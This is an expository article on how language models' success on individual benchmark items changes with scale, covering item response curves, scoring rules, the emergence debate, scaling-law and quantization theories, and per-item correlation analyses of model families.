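# How language models' success on single benchmark items changes with scale

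## What an item response curve is and how sharpness is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers often train families of models that share a design but differ in scale, which can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, or the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers compare the models in a family on benchmarks, which are collections of items (questions, problems or tasks) with a rule for marking the answers. The benchmark score is the average mark over all items, and it generally rises with scale. Researchers know less about whether a single item goes from failed to solved within a narrow range of scale or becomes only slightly more likely to be solved with each larger model.

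BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark of 204 tasks, contains an item that asks which film a row of emojis describes. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) describes how models of increasing size answered it. The simplest models produced surreal text, in one case a looping sentence about a man. Medium-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the largest model correctly answered *Finding Nemo* on its first attempt. Marked right or wrong, these answers score 0, 0 and 1, which looks like a sudden change. But *The Emoji Movie* is a better answer than the looping sentence because it is a film title, and right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for that. Quanta Magazine also reports that accuracy rose more gradually with model size when the organisers posed the emoji task in multiple-choice form.

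An item response curve is the probability that a model solves one given item, plotted against scale, normally on a logarithmic axis. If p_i(x) is the curve of item i at scale x, a benchmark of n items has the expected score

S(x) = [p_1(x) + p_2(x) + ... + p_n(x)] / n.

A rise from 40% to 50% on a 100-item test can therefore happen in several ways. Ten items may have gone from never solved to always solved, the chance of solving each of the 100 items may have risen by ten percentage points, or thirty items may have gone from unsolved to solved while twenty others went from solved to unsolved.

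### How graders score an item

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for scoring a multiple-choice item. The evaluator takes the log-likelihood of each option, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that text, and exponentiates it to recover the probability. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all listed options gives the choice-normalised probability. The item scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability among the listed options and 0 otherwise.

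Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct option of a four-option item and 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 to the wrong ones. The choice-normalised probability is 0.02/0.07, or 0.29, and the mark is 0. A larger model assigns 0.04 to the correct option and 0.035, 0.01 and 0.01 to the others. The choice-normalised probability rises modestly to 0.42, and the mark changes from 0 to 1.

When the model has to write its own answer, the simplest rule is exact match, which gives the output a 1 if it matches the reference text character for character. Programming items need a looser rule because many different programs can do the same job. Graders therefore run each program against unit tests, small checks that compare its output with the expected output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems graded this way.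 A problem counts as solved if the program passes its tests, but the tests can be too lenient. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, on which the measured single-sample success rate fell by up to 19.3%. Stricter tests can therefore shift an item's curve even when the models stay the same.

The evaluator must also choose how the model generates its answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which yields one fixed answer per model and prompt. Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

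### Four quantities under one name

Studies of scale use "the probability of solving an item" for at least four different things.

The likelihood of the reference answer is the probability a model assigns to that specific text. Measuring it requires no sampling, and it changes continuously, so it can show progress long before the model produces a correct answer. It also depends on the exact wording. A model that tends to write "The film is Finding Nemo" may assign a low probability to the title alone and still answer correctly nearly every time.

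The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of independently sampled answers that are correct. It can vary widely between items for the same model. Among the example HumanEval problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Codex-12B, a code-writing model with 12 billion parameters, has a pass rate of 0.9 on one, 0.17 on another and 0.005 on a third. Taking one sample of each would probably give one success and two failures, which would hide the large difference between 0.17 and 0.005. The study drew 200 samples per problem.

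Both of these describe one trained network. Retraining with a different seed (a number that fixes the random choices of a run) changes the initial weights and the order of the data, so one can also ask what share of retrained models solve an item. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) estimated this share for sentence classification with five sizes of BERT, a family of language models. For each size, they pretrained ten networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times. The resulting 50 models were all right or all wrong on most items, but on a sizeable fraction only some were right. Two mid-sized models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of the items, although their overall accuracies differed by just 0.1 percentage points. When one small model and one large model differ on an item, the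 difference may therefore be due to chance.

Results from single training runs can also change more abruptly with scale than the probability of success does. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain network size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy on the whole task exceeded 20%, so their result is about a skill rather than a single item. A single item can behave in the same way.

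Many studies pool items of similar difficulty, such as three-digit addition problems, and report the share that a model solves. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites measurements by Deep Ganguli and colleagues in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of these sums, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%. The 8% could mean that the middle model reliably solves eight sums in a hundred and never solves the rest, or that it solves any given sum about 8% of the time. The pooled share therefore approximates a single item's curve only if the items are alike.

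The table below gives invented values for a single emoji-film item and five models. The grader accepts any answer that names the right film.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Likelihood of the exact reference text | Pass rate over many samples | Mark for the greedy answer | Share of ten retrained models with a correct greedy answer | Share of 100 similar items solved greedily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
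| 10^20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| 10^21 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.15 |
| 10^22 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 10^23 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 10^24 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The item's greedy mark jumps from 0 to 1 between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, while its pass rate rises gradually across the whole table. These results are consistent because some wrong title is still more probable than the right one at 10^22 FLOP, the right one is the most probable at 10^23, and greedy decoding turns that change in order into a switch from wrong to right. The share of retrained models that answer correctly is between the two in sharpness, since the ten networks do not all switch at the same scale. With one model per size, greedy marks can only be 0 or 1, so any item that changes at all will look abrupt.

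### The logistic curve and its transition width

To compare items one needs a number for sharpness. The usual starting point is the logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-d(x - z))),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of scale. The difficulty z is the point on the axis at which the probability of success is one half. The discrimination d sets the steepness there. Both names come from item response theory (IRT), the branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of items from a table of responses.

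Rearranging the curve gives the odds of success, p/(1 - p) = exp(d(x - z)), and taking logarithms gives

ln(p/(1 - p)) = d(x - z).

So the log-odds rise in a straight line, by d for each factor of ten in scale. At p = 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1, hence x = z + (ln 9)/d. At p = 0.1 they are 1 to 9, hence x = z - (ln 9)/d. The distance between these points is the transition width:

w = 2 ln 9 / d ≈ 4.4/d.

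An item's width is the increase in compute, measured in factors of ten, that raises its success probability from 10% to 90%. An item with d = 10 and a midpoint at 10^22 FLOP has a width of 0.44, which is a 2.8-fold increase in compute. A model at 10^21 FLOP almost never solves this item, and a model at 10^23 FLOP almost always does. An item with the same midpoint and d = 1.5 has a width of 2.9, which is an 850-fold increase. Its success probability is 5% at 10^20 FLOP, 18% at 10^21, 50% at 10^22, 82% at 10^23 and 95% at 10^24.

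Very steep curves are hard to tell apart. If successive models in a family differ in scale by a factor of ten, an item with d = 10 and one with d = 100 can produce nearly the same data, a failure followed by a success, so the experiment gives only an upper limit on the width of the transition.

The addition scores can illustrate the calculation, though they describe a pool of sums rather than a single sum. A logistic curve through the 13-billion and 175-billion points (8% and 80%) has d = 3.4 per factor of ten in parameters, which means a transition over a roughly 20-fold increase in size. A curve through the 6-billion and 13-billion points (1% and 8%) is steeper, with d = 6.4 and a transition over a fivefold increase. The log-odds therefore rose faster per factor of ten before the jump from 8% to 80%, even though that jump stands out most on an ordinary plot of accuracy. The steeper slope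 is uncertain, because a few more or fewer correct sums would change the log-odds of the 1% score considerably.

An item's width also depends on whether scale is measured in parameters or training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so ten times the parameters means ten times the compute. The Cerebras-GPT models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so ten times the parameters means about a hundred times the compute. An item with a width of 1 in parameters would have a width of about 1 in compute for Pythia and about 2 for Cerebras-GPT.

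Real items may not follow this formula. When d is positive, the curve can only rise, so it cannot describe an item on which success falls over some range of scale. The curve also starts from zero, but the choice-normalised probability on a four-option item typically starts near a quarter, so the formula needs an added floor before a 10%-to-90% width makes sense.

### The dispute over emergence

Most of the argument about sharpness has concerned whole tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of cases in which a score stayed near chance over a range of scale and then climbed. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice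 exam in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10^22 FLOP and substantially better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. This was a practical worry because nobody could have predicted the later scores by extrapolating from the small models alone.

The same survey already contained much of the objection. Wei and colleagues noted that scoring long answers by exact match can make gradual improvement look sudden. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss, which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely, improved at scales where the scores did not change. They did not think this fully explained the sudden gains, because some of them occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit hardly applies.

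In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) modelled how exact-match scoring can make smooth improvement look sudden. They assumed that the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly with scale. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the probability of an exact match is roughly the one-token probability raised to the power L. For a five-token answer, one-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 give exact-match probabilities of about 0.03, 0.33 and 0.77. They concede that errors in real text are not independent, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones. To test the model, they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on multiplication and addition by the number of wrong tokens, and the gains became fairly steady instead of sudden. They also found that more than 92% of the hand-annotated emergent abilities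 on BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple-choice scoring.

The other half of their explanation was that the test sets were small. A test of n items can measure accuracy only in steps of 1/n, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-item test about nine times in ten. When they added test questions, every GPT-3 model they examined scored above chance on both arithmetic tasks. They claimed that some reported cases of emergence were products of the analysis, but did not deny emergence altogether.

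Later work has not settled the matter. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They add that accuracy on the longer sums still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% over roughly the last tenfold increase in model size, whichever axis is used to plot it. That description is fair, but the power-of-L model also predicts a steep climb there, so the steepness alone does not refute it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is harder for the sceptics to explain. It orders partly trained models by their loss on general text and finds a tipping point in their MMLU results under right-or-wrong accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities).

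All of these curves average over many items, so either side could be right about the average and still be wrong about single items. If every item flipped abruptly, each at its own scale, the average could still be smooth, so the steady curves of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo don't prove that single items improve steadily. An abrupt average suggests that many items changed over the same range, but each item's likelihood or pass rate may have risen gently even where its right-or-wrong mark rose steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues' point about small samples applies most strongly to a single item, which under greedy decoding is a test set of size one. Adding more questions improves the estimate of the average but not of that item's own curve. Measuring that curve more finely requires the likelihood of the item's answer, many samples from each model, or many training runs of the same model.

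## What theory predicts for a single item

Theory can yield both a gradual item response curve and an abrupt one, sometimes from the same change inside the model. The gradual curve comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the average loss of models of different sizes. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 1 means a loss of 0 and a probability of one half means a loss of 0.69. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, cite the law for the Chinchilla family of models:

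L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Larger models and more data shrink the second and third terms, while the 1.61 remains at any scale.

### A gradual curve from the loss on each token

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, apply the same form to a single answer. Suppose the loss on the i-th token of the correct answer is c_i N^-a, where c_i reflects how hard the token is and a is how fast its loss falls with size. The model then gives that token a probability of exp(-c_i N^-a). The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each taken given the tokens before it. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

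p(N) = exp(-c N^-a), with c = c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_L for an answer of L tokens.

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

ln(-ln p) = ln c - a ln N.

The term c N^-a equals 2.303 at p = 0.1 and 0.105 at p = 0.9, a ratio of about 22. To raise p from 0.1 to 0.9, N therefore has to grow by a factor of 22^(1/a), and this transition width doesn't depend on c. A longer answer has a larger c, which shifts the curve to larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis.

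| Exponent a | Growth in N that takes success from 10% to 90% | The same in factors of ten | Shift in N when the answer becomes ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22-fold | 1.3 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 480-fold | 2.7 | 100-fold |
| 0.34 | 8,700-fold | 3.9 | 870-fold |
| 0.3 | 29,000-fold | 4.5 | 2,200-fold |

The predicted transitions are very gradual. If the loss on an item's tokens fell with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, going from mostly failing the item to mostly solving it would take an increase of almost four orders of magnitude in parameters. For families such as Cerebras-GPT, whose training data grows in proportion to parameters, the same transition would span twice as many orders of magnitude in training compute.

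The result can be reconciled with the argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that long answers make smooth progress look sudden. If the one-token loss follows a power law, their one-token and five-token curves have the same width. The curves look different because an experiment covers a limited range of sizes, and within that range the one-token curve may already be levelling off while the five-token curve is in the middle of its climb.

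The curve is also lopsided. With a = 0.5, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 10% over a ninefold increase in size, from 10% to 50% over an 11-fold increase, and from 50% to 90% over a 43-fold increase. An evaluator who takes one sample per item will almost always record a failure at 0.1%, and so will mostly miss the hundredfold improvement from 0.1% to 10%.

### Where the derivation is weak

The formula applies to one answer text, but many items accept several. Hu and colleagues point out that even the string "123" can come from at least three token sequences in GPT-4's vocabulary. The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence that gives an accepted answer. If an item accepts two phrasings and a perfect model would use each half the time, the item's pass rate can approach 1, but the likelihood of either phrasing levels off at one half.

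That plateau is a case of irreducible loss, the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. If the answer has an irreducible loss of L0, the formula becomes exp(-L0) × exp(-c N^-a), which has a ceiling of exp(-L0). A ten-token answer with an irreducible loss of 0.05 per token has a ceiling of 0.61, so its success probability never reaches 90% and its 10%-to-90% width is undefined.

Arora and Goyal attribute the constant 1.61, the irreducible loss, to human writers' freedom to choose the next word, and they argue that a question with a definite answer leaves no such freedom. In their example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups has a loss of 0.69, which a better model could reduce to zero. It is therefore reasonable to assume zero irreducible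 loss for a question with one short answer, but not for an essay or a program whose reference text is one of many possible versions.

Hu and colleagues also assume the same exponent for every token in the answer, and unequal exponents would turn the straight line into a curve. I trust the assumption that each token's loss follows a power law least, because scaling laws describe averages over millions of tokens, and an average can follow a power law even when none of the individual losses do.

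The average law therefore leaves open how any single token improves.

### A step from a smoothly changing margin

Under greedy decoding or most-probable-option marking, an item's score depends on how likely the right answer is compared with the wrong ones. The margin m is the log-likelihood of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The item scores 1 when m is above zero and 0 when it is below. In the earlier four-option example, the right option's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.04 while the best wrong option's rose from 0.03 to 0.035, so the margin rose from -0.41 to +0.13. If the margin rises linearly with the logarithm of scale, it crosses zero about three quarters of the way between the two models on that scale, and the score jumps from 0 to 1 there.

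The jump has a width of zero however slowly the margin moves. Sampling gives a very different curve for the same item. For a one-token answer with a single serious rival, the chance of sampling the right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-m)),

which is a logistic curve in the margin. If the margin grows by 0.5 for each factor of ten in scale, the pass rate needs 4.4/0.5 = 8.8 factors of ten to go from 10% to 90%.

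Evaluators can move between these two results by changing the temperature, which divides the differences between log-likelihoods before the model samples. In this example, the width at temperature T is 4.4T/0.5 factors of ten, or 8.8 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and the width shrinks to zero. A reported width for a sampled item is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

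Retraining with different seeds adds a different kind of spread. Suppose that the margins of networks of the same size vary across seeds according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The share of networks that answer correctly under greedy decoding is then Φ(M/σ), where M is the average margin and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This share goes from 10% to 90% as M rises by 2.56σ. With σ = 0.2 and the same slope of 0.5, that rise requires about a tenfold increase in scale.

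When an answer has several tokens, greedy decoding has to choose correctly at every position. If only one text is correct, the item is solved once every token's margin is positive, so a longer answer tends to flip later but no less abruptly. An item can also flip more than once, because wrong answers can become more probable too as models grow. If the most probable wrong answer gains faster than the right one for a while, the margin can fall back below zero, and a larger model then fails an item that a smaller one solved.

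### Required steps and alternative circuits

Hu and colleagues use the straight line of F = ln(-ln p) against ln N as a baseline for judging whether success grows faster or slower than the simple law implies. F falls as success rises, from 1.93 at a success probability of 0.1% to 0.83 at 10% and -2.25 at 90%. A straight line means that the exponent a stays constant. A line that steepens with size shows accelerating growth, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence", and one that flattens shows decelerating growth.

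Their first result concerns an item that requires a chain of steps. Each step i succeeds with probability exp(-c_i N^-a_i), and the model has to get all of them right, so

F = ln(c_1 N^-a_1 + c_2 N^-a_2 + ...).

The slope of F at any size is minus a weighted average of the steps' exponents, where each step's weight is its share of the remaining loss. Steps that improve quickly soon have little loss left, so the weight shifts to the slower ones. The average exponent therefore falls and growth slows, unless all the exponents are equal.

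An item might have two steps, each with a loss of 1 at some starting size, whose losses fall with exponents of 0.8 and 0.3. At that size, the probability of success is 14% and the item's effective exponent is 0.55. At ten times the size, success is 52% and the exponent 0.42. At a hundred times, success is 76% and the exponent 0.35, because the slow step now accounts for most of the failures. Under this theory, needing many steps keeps success low in small models, but it also spreads the rise in success over a wider range of sizes. This conflicts with a common explanation of emergence, in which abilities appear suddenly because they need many steps.

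Their other result concerns alternatives. A model may contain several circuits, meaning parts of the network that carry out a particular computation, and any of them might solve the item. Hu and colleagues describe the outcome as majority voting, but their formula simply takes the circuit with the highest success probability:

F = the smallest of (ln c_i - a_i ln N) over all circuits i.

Each circuit gives a straight line, and the lowest of several straight lines can only get steeper as N grows. So growth accelerates when a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one.

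Suppose one circuit relies on memorised examples, with an exponent of 0.2, and another on a general method, with an exponent of 1. At the starting size, the first solves the item 5% of the time and the second almost never. The general method overtakes memorisation at 4.5 times that size. Success is 37% at ten times the starting size and 90% at a hundred times, compared with 15% and 30% for the memorising circuit alone. Success rates before the overtaking point don't indicate the faster rise that follows, but the curve has no jump, and its steepness on the F scale never exceeds that of the best circuit.

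The evidence for this mechanism is weak. Hu and colleagues measured eight BIG-bench tasks by repeated sampling. On five of them, growth accelerated, and a mixture of two circuits fitted the curves better than a straight line. But the mixture has more adjustable parameters than the line, and they call their validation superficial.

Pooling items can produce the same bend. If every item in a benchmark followed the simple law with a = 0.5, but half had c = 1 and half had c = 100, average success would rise from 45% to 51%, 68% and 86% as N rose from 100 to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 in the same units. F would fall successively by 0.15, 0.57 and 0.96, which looks like acceleration although no item has switched circuits. Hu and colleagues expected difficulty to vary little within their tasks, because each task consists of constructed examples of one skill, but telling the two explanations apart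 requires a curve for each item.

### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the smooth average from abrupt changes. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a quantum or not. In their model, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful first. The frequency with which quanta are needed follows a power law, so the k-th most used quantum matters on a share of tokens proportional to k^-(α+1).

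In the simplest version each token depends on one quantum, and its loss drops from a fixed high value to a fixed low value when the network learns that quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has the high loss on every token that needs a later one. Adding up those tokens gives

excess loss ∝ (n+1)^-(α+1) + (n+2)^-(α+1) + ... ≈ constant × n^-α.

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters C, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta, and the excess loss falls as N^-α. Michaud and colleagues also assume that a network needs a certain number of examples of a quantum to learn it. With D training examples, the number of quanta learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(-α/(α+1)).

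In this model, an item that depends only on quantum k has a transition width of zero, because networks with at least kC parameters have the quantum and smaller ones don't. The position of the jump depends on how often the training text uses the skill. A skill used a tenth as often needs ten times the data and, with α = 0.083, about 8.4 times the parameters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if one could measure this frequency, one could use it to forecast the ability.

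To test the idea, the researchers built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to report whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The average loss fell smoothly as network width and the amount of data increased, while the loss on each subtask stayed high up to some scale and then dropped. So many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth scaling law. But the researchers had built separate subtasks and power-law frequencies into the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether language has the same structure.

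The language experiment measured the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of test text. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model's loss did not fit it. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes.

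Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling tokens that depend on a single quantum monogenic and those that depend on many polygenic. A polygenic item can have a gradual curve even though each quantum is learned abruptly. If an answer token depends on five quanta and each lowers the loss by 1, its probability goes from 0.7% to 2%, 5%, 14%, 37% and 100% as the network learns them. If it depends on fifty quanta that each lower the loss by 0.1, no jump exceeds ten percentage points, and the curve would look smooth if the quanta were learned at network sizes spread over several factors of ten.

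This flexibility makes the model hard to refute with per-token curves, because enough small steps can approximate any steady improvement. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might more simply explain the many tokens whose loss falls gradually. They also trained only one model of each size, so a sharp drop in loss on a single token could be noise from the random seed.

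"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that models learn, by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently. Two tokens went into the same group if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about -1.24, whereas the theory implies -1.08. The paper puts the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but too rough to be strong support for it.

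### Evidence from individual tokens since then

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, provide the most direct support for step-like learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss across training steps, amounts of data and model sizes. Most of a token's improvement fell within a limited interval, and the location of that interval varied much more between tokens than the shape of the curve did. The loss on the example tokens dropped at similar times in three training runs with different seeds, so seed noise is a less likely explanation for those drops. Frequent tokens generally improved earlier than rare ones, as the quantization model predicts.

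A learning step of this kind is usually much smaller than a change from failed to solved. The median fitted drop in loss was 0.815. In natural-log units, the standard for this loss, that multiplies a token's probability by about 2.3, for example from 10% to 23%. If an item is scored by greedy decoding, the same drop could make the right answer more probable than its rival and change the result from failed to solved, even though the pass rate over sampled answers would rise only modestly.

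Wang and colleagues' results for model size also cover a narrow range. They trained 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters, a 12-fold range in computation per token. Under the gradual law with a = 0.5, an item's full transition takes a 480-fold increase in parameters. A 12-fold range would cover only part of that transition, and an S-curve with four adjustable numbers might fit that part well too. Their case for localised learning is therefore stronger for training time, where they could follow one model through many checkpoints, than for model size.

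Other researchers accept that skills are separate but dispute how networks acquire them. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, extends the quantization model and concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so success on even a monogenic item would rise over a range of scales rather than all at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original model accurately predicts the scaling exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative in which learning one skill triggers learning of the next. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that the resulting groups often match no recognisable skill, and that the model leaves out how skills build on each other.

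A network's performance can also jump after gradual changes inside the network. In the experiments of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks slowly built up useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. If language models learn to solve benchmark items this way, a sharp rise in success on an item would not mean that the model acquired the skill all at once.

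*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why a more expressive network design should scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint law for parameters and data. Neither application tests whether quanta exist, and smooth scaling laws may also have explanations that don't require a list of separately learned skills. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives power laws from interference between features that share the same dimensions, from averaging across layers, and from the way training adjusts output probabilities.

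### Why a benchmark average cannot decide

Both kinds of item curve can produce the same benchmark score at every scale. Suppose each item has a normal-shaped curve, Φ((x - z)/s), with x and z defined as for the logistic curve and s as the item's spread. A small s means a sharp item. If the difficulties themselves follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation r, the average score is

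S(x) = Φ((x - μ) / √(s² + r²)).

The average depends only on the sum s² + r², so sharp items with widely scattered difficulties can give the same curve as gradual items with similar difficulties. For example, the square root of the sum is 1.020 for s = 0.2 and r = 1.0, and 1.019 for s = 0.7 and r = 0.74. But the success rate on a single item rises from 10% to 90% over a 3.3-fold increase in scale when s = 0.2, and over a 62-fold increase when s = 0.7.

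| Scale relative to the midpoint, in factors of ten | Average score, sharp items (s = 0.2, r = 1.0) | Average score, gradual items (s = 0.7, r = 0.74) | One item of middle difficulty, sharp case | One item of middle difficulty, gradual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1.0 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| -0.5 | 31.2% | 31.2% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| +0.5 | 68.8% | 68.8% | 99.4% | 76.2% |
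| +1.0 | 83.7% | 83.7% | 100.0% | 92.3% |

The two averages never differ by more than about 0.03 percentage points. With one answer per item, a benchmark would need more than a million items for that difference to equal one standard error. Testing more model sizes would hardly help tell them apart, since the curves nearly coincide at every size.

An abrupt rise in a task's average score is ambiguous too. Michaud and colleagues note that it can happen because the task depends on one quantum, or because networks learn its many quanta at about the same scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no simple family of formulas covers all three of the patterns seen across tasks, which are steady improvement, leveling off and getting worse with scale.

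Having a model answer the same items more than once can distinguish the two cases in the table. Suppose the spread s comes from random sampling, and a model at the midpoint answers every item twice. Its average score is 50% in both cases. If the items are sharp, most are either well within the model's ability or well beyond it, so its two answers get the same mark about 91% of the time. With gradual items, the marks match only about 68% of the time. A test of a hundred items would usually be enough to detect this difference. If the spread instead comes from differences between training runs, it won't show up in two answers from one network, and the comparison requires two separately trained networks.

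## Tracking the likelihood of the correct answer

Plotting a separate curve for every item in a benchmark takes the least compute when the curves show the likelihood of the correct answer, which requires no sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for multiple-choice items and found that the likelihood of the correct answer rose steadily with training compute on nearly all of them. Scores on the same items tracked compute much less closely, mainly because they also depended on the probability the models gave to the wrong answers.

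### A correlation for every item

The study scored five model families on twelve benchmarks. These include ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a described event. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT contain models of different sizes. For OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, the points on each curve are checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of a single model with 7 billion parameters, so compute rises only with longer training. The INCITE checkpoints run from 240 billion to 1 trillion tokens, only about a fourfold range of compute.

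For each item and model family, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between the item's score and compute. Their main measure, Spearman's correlation, uses only the rank order of the models. It equals 1 if every model with more compute has a higher score, -1 if every model with more compute has a lower one, and about 0 if there is no relation. They reached the same conclusions with Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, and Kendall's, which counts the pairs of models in which the one with more compute also has the higher score.

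| Score for the item | How it follows from the score above | ARC-Challenge items with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right option | | about 90% |
| Probability of the right option | Exponentiate | about 90% |
| Choice-normalised probability | Divide by the total for all listed options | about 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right option has the highest probability, otherwise 0 | lower still |

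Exponentiating the log-likelihood of the correct answer keeps the models in the same order, so it cannot change a rank correlation with compute. Dividing the resulting probability by the total for the answer options changes the correlation a great deal. Using the Brier score instead of this choice-normalised probability makes little further difference, so a continuous score isn't enough to restore the correlation with compute. Ranked by their correlation with compute, the scores fell in the same order for at least 82.4% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, whichever type of correlation the researchers used.

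A short identity helps to explain the fall from 90% to 40%. If p is the probability of the right option, M the total probability of all listed options and q the choice-normalised probability, then p = M × q, and

ln p = ln M + ln q.

M grows when a model learns what sort of text tends to follow a science question, which makes the wrong options more likely as well as the right one. Only q reflects a preference for the right option over the others. In the four-option example from the first section, the right option's probability doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. About 44% of that gain in log-likelihood came from M, which rose from 0.07 to 0.095, and the rest came from q. The 90% figure therefore includes a good deal of improvement that doesn't help the model distinguish the right option from the wrong ones.

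The 40% figure still reflects real improvement. If seven models' scores were in random order, their Spearman correlation with compute would exceed 0.75 only about 2% of the time.

The low correlations for accuracy are harder to interpret, because part of the drop comes from how the correlation is calculated. Suppose that only the largest of the seven Cerebras-GPT models solves an item. The item flips cleanly from wrong to right, but its Spearman correlation is just 0.61, because six of the models tie at zero. A clean flip between the fourth and fifth models has a correlation of 0.87, the highest possible with right-or-wrong scores from seven models. The correlation is undefined for an item that every model solves or that none does. A correlation below 0.75 on accuracy can therefore come from an item that flips back and forth or from one that flips once near the end of the range.

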